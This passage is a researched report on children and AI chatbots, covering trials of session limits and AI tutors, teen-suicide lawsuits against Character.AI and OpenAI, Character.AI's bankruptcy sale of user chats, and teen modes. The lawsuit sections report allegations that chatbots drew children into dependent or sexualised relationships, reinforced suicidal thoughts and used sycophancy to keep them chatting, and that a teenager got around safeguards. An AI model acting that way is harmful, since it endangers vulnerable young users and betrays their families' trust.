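None of these trials tested long sessions. The Replika trial required ten minutes a day, and the French trial required one conversation. If a few minutes a day can slightly reduce contact with friends, three hours might reduce it a lot, but the effect could level off. Long sessions could also cause a different problem, such as lost sleep.

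Fréget and colleagues' existing sample is large enough to compare adults in their late teens and early twenties with older ones. A stronger effect among the youngest adults would justify more concern about under-18s, though extending the finding to them would still be a guess. The preferences that Kim and colleagues collected can't supply the missing evidence about under-18s, because the parents were choosing a chatbot for their child and not for themselves.

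### A trial that could test session length

An ethical trial would take teenagers who already have long sessions and shorten some of them. Researchers could recruit users aged 13 to 17, with their consent and a parent's, and randomly assign them to one of three groups for eight weeks:

| Group | Limit |
|---|---|
| Usual use | None |
| Shorter sessions | The chat pauses for an hour after every 45 minutes, with no daily limit |
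| Less chat in total | Half of the child's usual daily time, in one sitting if the child wishes |

If only total hours matter, the last group should benefit most. If long unbroken sessions cause the harm, the middle group should improve even if those children chat for almost as long in total. Homework and companionship would need separate limits, or at least separate analysis, because cutting off a pupil halfway through an essay could itself be harmful.

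Wristbands could record sleep, and short questions on random evenings could track mood and loneliness. Longer questionnaires at the start, at eight weeks and at six months would cover friendships and emotional reliance. The company would supply chat logs, but an independent university should do the random assignment and the analysis, because the company has money at stake.

By the same formula as before, the trial would need about 700 teenagers in each group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. If a quarter drop out, as in the Chinese study, it would have to recruit about 930 per group, or 2,800 for all three. Judging by OpenAI's figure for sessions of over three hours, a large provider could find that many.

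Some participants would be attached to their chatbots, and a sudden limit could distress them. The researchers could tighten the limit gradually over two weeks, offer every group the same access to a counsellor, and let an independent panel stop the trial if one group did clearly worse. Teenagers in immediate danger should get help from a clinician instead of a place in the trial.

Some children would also get around the limit by opening another chatbot. Researchers should still count them in their assigned group. Children who obey a limit are probably those who find it easiest to stop, so comparing only them with everyone else would bring back the problem of self-selection. Keeping everyone in their assigned group would measure the limit's effect in practice, including evasion, which a company or parent needs to know before imposing one.

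Requiring parental consent would bias the trial's sample. Children who hide a companion chatbot from their parents won't ask them to sign a form, so the trial would miss some of the most secretive users. An ethics board might let 16- and 17-year-olds join without a parent's signature, but the researchers would have to accept the bias among younger children.

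## Trials of AI tutors and homework help

Researchers have run more trials of chatbots for learning than for companionship, and several of the learning trials included children. The results depend heavily on how researchers test the pupils. Marks earned with a chatbot reflect its help as well as the pupil's own ability, so researchers have to test pupils again without it to find out what they have learned.

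### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a plain chatbot and a guided tutor at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had the plain chatbot, which worked much like ChatGPT, and a third had the guided tutor, which gave hints and held back the answers. Both programs ran on GPT-4, a model far behind today's.

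KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results, compared with the textbook group:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% more | No difference |

If the textbook group had solved 10 practice problems and scored 60 on the test (both invented figures), the pupils with the plain chatbot would have solved about 15 problems and scored about 50. Those with the guided tutor would have solved about 23 and scored 60. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice.

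The guided tutor avoided the harm, but its pupils learned no more than the textbook group despite solving more than twice as many problems. A parent or teacher who sees only the finished homework could easily think the pupils had learned a great deal. Current models make fewer mistakes, which helps pupils who want an explanation but also those who want something to copy.

### Three trials from 2026

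Results from three larger trials came out in 2026. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google and its partner Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a feature that makes Gemini teach through questions, in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the exercise website Khan Academy, in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

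| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Supervision | Teachers planned and led the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs | A teacher or specialist led groups of about four to eight | Lecturers chose the tutor's materials, but students used it on their own |
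| Amount of use | About 15 hours | About 30 minutes of practice a week, with few messages to the tutor | 15% of students used it |
| Outcome (standard deviations) | 0.26 higher in maths | 0.06 to 0.08 higher in maths over a year | Final grades 0.37 lower |
| Who gained or lost | Stronger pupils gained most | No clear difference between groups | Students whose parents had not been to university lost most |

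#### Sierra Leone

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra progress, a figure that is high partly because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically progress slowly. The 0.26 estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini, which makes Google's commercial interest less of a worry.

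The trial tested a style of lesson as much as a chatbot, because teachers set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion afterwards. Teachers of the other classes had the same training but taught as usual. Pupils with Gemini mostly stayed on the subject, and only 5 percent of their conversations focused on direct answers. They had less opportunity to drift off topic than a child at home because they sat with a partner and had a teacher in the room.

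Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The trial's estimated gain was about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below. *Teaching with Gemini* lists motivation, digital skills and reading as likely barriers for weaker pupils.

#### Tennessee

The Tennessee pupils gained about as much as earlier research would predict for pupils using Khan Academy without an AI tutor, possibly because they rarely used the tutor. In the second year, 96 percent of the pupils with usable records messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it in only about one in six of the sessions where they got something wrong.

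About 39 percent of pupils' messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13 percent were low-effort replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 percent were off-task, including requests for jokes. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it.

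The trial therefore shows more about whether pupils ask for help than about whether the help works. The comparison was also demanding, because pupils in the other classes still had remedial lessons, and most of their schools used other maths software in those lessons.

#### Maryland

The Maryland result is the most worrying of the three and the hardest to explain. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

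But only 15 percent of students used the tutor, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). If the tutor lowered only its users' grades, and 15 percent of those with access used it, users would have to lose a mean of 0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student almost to the bottom of the class. If the 15 percent is instead a share of everyone in the study, including students without access, the loss would still be about 1.2 standard deviations per user.

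Neither figure is plausible, so something besides students' own use of the tutor probably contributed. Professors who had the tutor may have changed how they taught, or may by chance have set fewer online activities or graded more strictly. With only 15 professors in each group, chance matters a good deal. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, grades fell by 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

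In the records of what students asked the tutor, about 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. The university has held off making the tutor more widely available.

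### Why the results differ

The gap between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee results is smaller than it looks. The full-year Tennessee estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.13, which overlaps with the interval for Sierra Leone. Pupils in Sierra Leone also used the program more intensively. They gained about 0.016 standard deviations per hour, compared with 0.007 in Tennessee, so their gain was about twice as large per hour, compared with about four times as large in the headline results.

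The remaining difference could come from what other teaching pupils had. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, so a program that explains fractions may add more there than in an American remedial class of six. The tests also differed. The Sierra Leone test followed the local curriculum, while Tennessee used a general assessment that may have missed some of what pupils had practised.

Teachers also differed in how much they required. In Sierra Leone, working with Gemini was the lesson, whereas pupils in Tennessee could do the exercises without using Khanmigo and students in Maryland could ignore the tutor altogether. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of structure directly with more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils. An AI tutor clearly improved results on the practised material only when pupils had to get three questions right in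 a row before moving on. A week later there was no clear overall gain.

Several other trials found benefits under favourable conditions:

- **British secondary schools.** In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils received maths help by chat. Those whose tutor worked from AI drafts solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those with a human tutor alone. The human tutors checked every AI message before sending it.
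- **Nineteen universities.** *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) let instructors build AI tools for problems in their own classes, instead of giving everyone the same tutor.
- **American undergraduates.** In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test without it. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores a little.

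*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The Maryland result is therefore unusual, but the programs and students differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one program or student.

### How thin the evidence is

In a November 2026 review for a Stanford research centre, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 1,686 papers in a repository on AI in education. Only 52, about 3 percent, met their standard for showing cause and effect. Forty-two of those covered tools for students. Most of the studies added since the review's earlier edition took place in universities, but five of the new student studies were in American schools, where the earlier edition had none.

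The repository consists mainly of preprints, so it may miss some journal articles. The review also stops at June 2026, before the Tennessee and Maryland papers came out. Neither gap matters much, because adding two trials would still leave very few on schoolchildren.

Walker and colleagues found that AI was more promising when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. Some American studies found that gains lasted between three days and a week. None of the evidence shows whether they last longer, so parents can't yet learn from trials whether a year of using chatbots for homework leaves a child better or worse at maths.

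### A child alone at home

None of the three 2026 trials tested children doing homework alone at home. The pupils in Sierra Leone and Tennessee had an adult in the room. The Maryland students chose when and how to use the tutor, as a child at home does, but they were undergraduates. The Turkish pupils had ordinary access to a chatbot, but they used it in scheduled practice sessions.

At home, a child may care more about finishing before bed than about understanding the work, and if one chatbot keeps asking her questions, she can open another that gives answers. Motivation matters even in school. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. LA School Report describes a program in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected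 two 30-minute sessions.

Pupils who rarely use AI tutors may still often use chatbots for homework. A pupil who ignores Khanmigo at school may paste the whole worksheet into ChatGPT at home, because that is faster than working through Khanmigo's questions.

The closest evidence on this comes from a June 2026 study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which FutureEd describes. It used records from an online maths platform with school and college students. Some problems were text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. According to Walker and colleagues, after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, and did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests.

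This comparison helps rule out many other explanations, such as a general decline in effort, because those should affect both kinds of problem. It can't rule out a change that affected only text problems, such as weaker reading, and the researchers did not observe students using chatbots. But the data come from ordinary practice rather than lessons arranged for a trial, and the result is consistent with the Turkish result.

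The learning trials also don't show what happens in a long session, because they measured marks and messages about schoolwork and didn't track what pupils did for the rest of the evening.

### Designs that keep pupils working

OpenAI has built several features for this situation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the August announcement of its version for under-18s, describes three:

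- Study Mode guides the user through a problem with questions, small steps and checks of understanding.
- Homework reminders appear when the software judges that a teenager is trying to shortcut an assignment, and direct her to Study Mode.
- Study Hours let a teenager or parent choose times when Study Mode is on by default.

OpenAI cites general research showing that people remember more when they recall and explain material than when they only reread it. The company also mentions "promising gains" in its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but gives no figures. No independent trial of any of the three features appears to have been published yet.

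Trials of similar designs have had conflicting results. The guided tutor in Turkey withheld answers and avoided the harm that the plain chatbot caused. But in an experiment with 199 American college students that Walker and colleagues describe, students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. Two other university trials found no significant benefit from making students attempt a task before getting AI help, or from giving help when they seemed to be struggling. In a German experiment with 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9, adding study prompts to a chatbot didn't improve learning either.

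The students' purpose may explain some of this. The American students were taking part in an online experiment and had no homework due, so they had little reason to copy an answer and stop reading, whereas a pupil with a deadline may do so. If so, withholding answers would help most with compulsory homework and could hinder pupils who study because they want to.

A homework reminder also depends on the software correctly identifying why a pupil is asking. "What's the answer to question 4?" could be an attempt to cheat or a check on work already done. Too many mistakes would annoy honest pupils and might send them to another chatbot. Study Hours avoid this problem by applying at a set time, but they affect only ChatGPT and are a default, which is weaker than a rule.

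OpenAI could test Study Hours by switching them on for a random half of the teenagers whose families agree to take part. Schools would supply the teenagers' results from ordinary exams taken without a chatbot. Homework marks would not be enough, because a chatbot can raise them without pupils learning more, as happened with practice scores in Turkey.

### Schools as overseers

A teacher who can't watch a child's evening session can still check the next morning what she remembers. If her homework is excellent but she can't do a similar problem in class, the teacher has good reason to ask how she did the homework. This check works with any chatbot and doesn't require access to her messages. It is less useful for essays, since a pupil may write worse under time pressure.

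Schools can do more with a program they provide themselves. In Tennessee, teachers could follow pupils' progress on a dashboard and adjust the exercises. In Arizona, teachers assigned the problems on Goblins, an AI maths tutor that Barshay describes. Half of the 6,000 pupils did at least two problems a week. That is a much higher rate of regular use than many educational programs achieve, and teachers' control over the assignments may have helped. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who did less, but they may have been more motivated, so this doesn't show that Goblins caused the gain.

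The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, have chosen to restrict chatbots instead. In late summer 2026, New York City officials were still deciding whether and how to use AI teaching tools, according to Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors*. In September the city announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

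A district can block chatbots on its own laptops and network. This could make a difference for younger children, since many of those who use AI do so on school devices. But the district can't block ChatGPT on a pupil's own phone at home. New York's ban also doesn't cover high school students, who use chatbots the most.

Such restrictions remove the supervised use with the most favourable evidence, but pupils can still use chatbots unsupervised for homework. The loss may be small, because Tennessee's pupils gained about as much as they probably would have from Khan Academy without AI. The rules also give teachers a clear reason to set more work in class, where they can see pupils doing it. At home, parents and the companies that run the chatbots have to enforce any limit.

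## Deaths, lawsuits and the end of teen chat on Character.AI

Lawsuits over children's deaths contain the most detailed public accounts of what individual children discussed with chatbots. Most of these cases involve children confiding in chatbots or role-playing with them, though in one of the best-known cases the boy started out using the chatbot for schoolwork.

### What a case file contains

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's untested version of events. The company's reply is just as partisan. If the company asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. A ruling that lets the case continue is therefore not evidence that the allegations are true. A judge or jury makes findings of fact at trial, but cases often settle before then. None of the family lawsuits described here has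 produced a verdict.

Chat records are usually the strongest evidence in these cases. They show what the child typed and when, and unlike Aura's keystroke records, they include the chatbot's replies. But a complaint contains only the excerpts the lawyers chose, perhaps a few pages out of thousands, and leaves out conversations in which nothing went wrong. Each side can demand the fuller record during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but much of that material never becomes public.

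Clinical case reports, in which doctors describe a patient in a medical journal, could fill some of the gaps. A psychiatrist can record a teenager's earlier symptoms, sleep and medication, may be able to tell whether a low mood began before the heavy chatting, and, unlike a plaintiff, isn't seeking damages. But doctors tend to write up unusual patients, so these reports can't show how common a problem is either. Most of the public detail about minors comes from legal complaints and journalists' interviews with parents.

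### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the maker of Character.AI that October. The complaint alleged that a manipulative, human-like chatbot drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

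According to the complaint, he had used the app for about ten months. He spent more and more time alone in his bedroom, left his school basketball team and got into trouble in class. His parents saw these changes, restricted his phone and took him to a therapist, but they didn't know how attached he had become to a chatbot character.

Character.AI's main defence was that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in 2026. The court dismissed the Garcia case in October. No court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death of Garcia's son.

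### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. According to the complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began to confide in it. This progression was common in the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues.

An amended complaint alleges that his messages rose from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing language about self-harm rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. If both April figures are right, he sent about 50 such messages a day, up from perhaps one a day in January. Software that tracked the conversation over weeks would almost certainly have detected this increase. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but that nobody stepped in. His parents learned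 what he had been discussing when they searched his phone after his death.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had serious risk factors long before he used it, and that he broke the company's terms by getting around the safeguards and using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. Both accounts of the chats can be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still carry on a dangerous conversation, and only the child sees the recommendations.

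The most useful evidence about long sessions is a statement that OpenAI published outside the pleadings on the day the Raines sued. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Because this admission was against OpenAI's interest, it is more credible than a claim by either side's lawyers. It concerned the models of 2025 and doesn't show how much of the problem remains in newer ones.

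The case is still open. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December the number had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the questions the cases share, but each family must still prove its own claim.

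Most of the people in the early ChatGPT cases were adults. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces a motion that discusses eight of them. Five involved deaths, and only two involved minors, Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. The others who died were 23, 26 and 48. This doesn't show that adults face a greater risk than children, since far more adults may use ChatGPT.

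### Other families

The other families who sued Character.AI included the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died by suicide, and two Texas families who alleged that its chatbots had harmed an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old.

A more recent case against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT about philosophy. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group whose lawyers helped bring the case, says the chatbot led him unprompted into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It also says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These claims set the case apart from Garcia and Raine in a way that matters for oversight. But they come from the plaintiffs, and families and police don't always know about a teenager's earlier distress.

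His father describes "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. If this account is right, a daily time limit would have done little. A filter for dangerous words would also have worked poorly, because a pupil's essay on Aristotle would use the same vocabulary. A person or program would have had to follow the argument across several conversations to notice the danger.

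### Lawsuits by states

States have sued on different grounds. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, each in its own state court.

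*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the eight October complaints. The main charge is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, and argue that some safeguards are easy to get around. They describe some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to build dependency and keep people chatting. A second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. The complaints also mention harm to critical thinking, which is the closest they come to the arguments about homework.

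The eight complaints share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are much closer to one investigation than to eight. They also raise a narrower question than the family suits, because under consumer protection law a state can generally win by showing that a company misled people about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A victory for the states would therefore be much stronger evidence about OpenAI's claims than about how long sessions affect children.

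On 13 October, a mother filed a separate proposed class action in federal court on behalf of herself and her two children. It also concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data.

### How Character.AI closed open-ended chat

Character.AI first tried to make teenagers' chats safer without ending them. In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, it announced a separate model for under-18s and a notice after an hour on the app. In March 2025 it added a weekly email that parents could receive if their child agreed. The email showed how long the child had spent on the app and with which characters, but not the conversations.

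In October 2025 the company went further and announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then closed the feature to them by 25 November. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. It replaced open-ended chat with Stories, in which users steer an illustrated plot by choosing from options the app supplies. This gives a child much less room to confide in a character.

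Many children still used the platform after the change. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, published almost a year later, cites company filings that reported roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, and about two hours of use a day. The two hours may be an average for all users rather than for children. If it applies to children, many were still having long sessions, though presumably with Stories and other features. Some teenagers may have kept chatting on accounts with an adult's birth date, and others may have moved to another companion app. The company's user numbers can't show how many did either.

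Researchers could use the ban to compare teenagers who used Character.AI heavily before November 2025 with similar teenagers who used other companion apps, and see whether their sleep or friendships changed. They would need records from before the ban, which few people outside the companies have.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to KQED, its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, difficulty making a profit and potential investors' worries about litigation in a sworn declaration. Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The lawsuits evidently put pressure on the company,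 but it had also never found a reliable way to pay for its chatbots, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that litigation alone can close a companion app.

The company then put its assets up for sale under court supervision. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without any user data. The dispute was over the rest of the business, which included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and doctors. The data link each chat to a profile and an IP address, and include risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged.

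State attorneys general had tried early on to set nine conditions for any sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract left out all nine conditions. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated the day before. Hong (2026) found in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed agreement set a price of $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities and did not restrict how the buyer could use or share the data.

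The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and that federal law bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. At the states' urging, the court had also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who reviews how a sale would affect users.

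Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. In its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and characters. The announcement and the earlier court proceedings address some of the states' objections better than others.

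| What the states objected to | Position after the auction |
|---|---|
| The sale would include minors' chats | The company says no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer |
| The buyer could use or resell the data freely | The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but announced no binding limits |
| The buyer would get models trained on sensitive chats | The AI models are part of the sale |
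| Nobody knew who was behind the bidder | The company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, after the judge required it |

The News International reports that the deal covers all 21 million accounts. The company's statement about minors is more specific and probably a better guide to the final terms, but it may not protect every chat written by a minor. A 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date has an adult account, and a girl who confided in a character at 16 may have turned 18 since. The states asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, which would include hers. The company's promise refers to "accounts of under-18 users" and might not cover them.

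Leaving the chats behind also doesn't undo their use in training. Jones notes that Character.AI's documentation says it trains its models on users' interactions, and argues that the judge should pause the sale until the company shows how it built them. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, imposed a stronger remedy in 2022, when it required WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy models built with data from children under 13. It is still only an allegation that Character.AI's models contain unlawfully collected data.

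The announcement leaves open what will happen to the children's records that don't transfer. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but destroy one of the largest records of teenagers' long sessions with companion chatbots, which families might need as evidence and researchers could use to study patterns of harm. The court could let an independent body keep a secure copy for a limited time, though many of the children would understandably prefer deletion.

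The judge, Brendan Shannon, was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month. The cash part of the bid equals about three months of the company's recent losses. Unless the new owner can run the platform much more cheaply, it will need more revenue from the remaining users, and may be tempted to keep them chatting for longer.

### What cases can and can't establish

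A complete chat record can prove that a safeguard failed. One authentic log of a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice shows that this can happen, however rare it is. Logs can also show whether the chatbot offered help and whether the company's software flagged the conversation.

Lawsuits and bankruptcies can also reveal what companies knew and would otherwise keep to themselves, but they do so late and usually after someone has been hurt. Character.AI's risk scores became widely known because the company was selling them. The scores suggest that it could identify some users as a concern, but this doesn't show how accurate the scores were or what staff did with them. According to the attorneys general, the company also gave bidders information about its safety failures that it hadn't shared with the court, the states or users.

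The number of lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause deaths. Suppose five million teenagers use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would otherwise die by suicide each year, roughly the American rate for older teenagers. About 500 users would die in a year if the chatbot had no effect, 550 if it raised the risk by a tenth, and 450 if it lowered the risk by a tenth. In all three cases, hundreds of families could find recent chats on their child's phone, some of them disturbing. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare death rates among similar teenagers who did and didn't use the chatbot.

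It is also hard to establish what would have happened to a particular child without the chatbot. A suicidal teenager might have gone to a friend, searched the internet or told nobody. OpenAI relies on this uncertainty when it points to earlier risk factors in the Raine case, but its argument isn't conclusive. A bad reply may harm vulnerable children most, and a company can foresee that some of its users will be vulnerable.

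The lawsuits are a poor basis for judging whether chatbots do children more good than harm overall, because courts hear about harms and almost never about benefits. If a chatbot persuades a girl to tell her mother that she is thinking about suicide, the family has no reason to sue. Smaller harms rarely get to court either, because few parents would hire a lawyer over lost sleep or a bad maths grade.

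These cases are more useful for working out which kinds of oversight might have helped. In Garcia, by the family's account, adults noticed a change in the boy but lacked information about his chats. In Raine, the company's software allegedly had many warning signs but alerted no one who could help. An accurate alert from the provider to a parent might have made a difference in either case, if the parent responded well. In the Habib case, there may have been no long sessions for a parent to notice and no obvious warning signs for the software to flag.

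## Teen modes and tests with accounts posing as children

In September 2025, after the death of Adam Raine, OpenAI announced that it was working on a system to identify teenagers and restrict their use of ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. On 18 August 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a teen mode. Teen modes are versions of chatbots with stricter behaviour and features for users known or predicted to be under 18. Outsiders can test them by posing as children, without waiting for a lawsuit to reveal real conversations.

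### How ChatGPT for Teens works

Teenagers use the same app as adults. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the testing arm of Common Sense Media, describes the teen mode as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for certain accounts. It has four main parts:

- **Age flag.** OpenAI marks an account as under 18 because of a stated birth date, a verified age or a software estimate.
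- **Instructions and training.** The model has separate rules for under-18s. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI also built teen safety into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
- **Filters.** Separate software can check messages against a written policy. OpenAI has published policies of this kind for other developers, covering areas such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic role-play.
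- **Product limits.** The app can suggest breaks, warn a teenager before she uploads a private image, and shut down during hours that she or a parent has chosen.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the rules for under-18s, and the company tightened them for the August launch. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It should take extra care not to bring up friendship first, and it should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even without graphic detail.

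These rules would make ChatGPT less like the "relational" chatbot that most children preferred in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky point out that teenagers can still change its tone, by choosing the "friendly" setting or turning up the warmth and enthusiasm. They argue that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot says about itself.

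ChatGPT for Teens suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). At the launch, OpenAI also promised cues that "consistently identify ChatGPT as AI". OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes only reminders that "may" encourage breaks and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool.

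The Youth AI Safety Institute compared the teen mode on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and detected no meaningful difference in language, topics or complexity. One set of rules will probably be too loose for some teenagers or too strict for others.

### What other companies allow

Companies disagree about whether children should use their chatbots. Anthropic's terms allow only adults to use Claude. In 2025, Google began letting children under 13 use Gemini if a parent manages their account. It applies stricter content rules to them and to teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*, a page of early ratings, lists the under-13 version as "High Risk".

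Snap has offered its My AI chatbot to users from the age of 13 and lets parents turn it off. xAI's terms have allowed teenagers to use Grok with a parent's permission. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version, but keep its general assistant available to them. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those for chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

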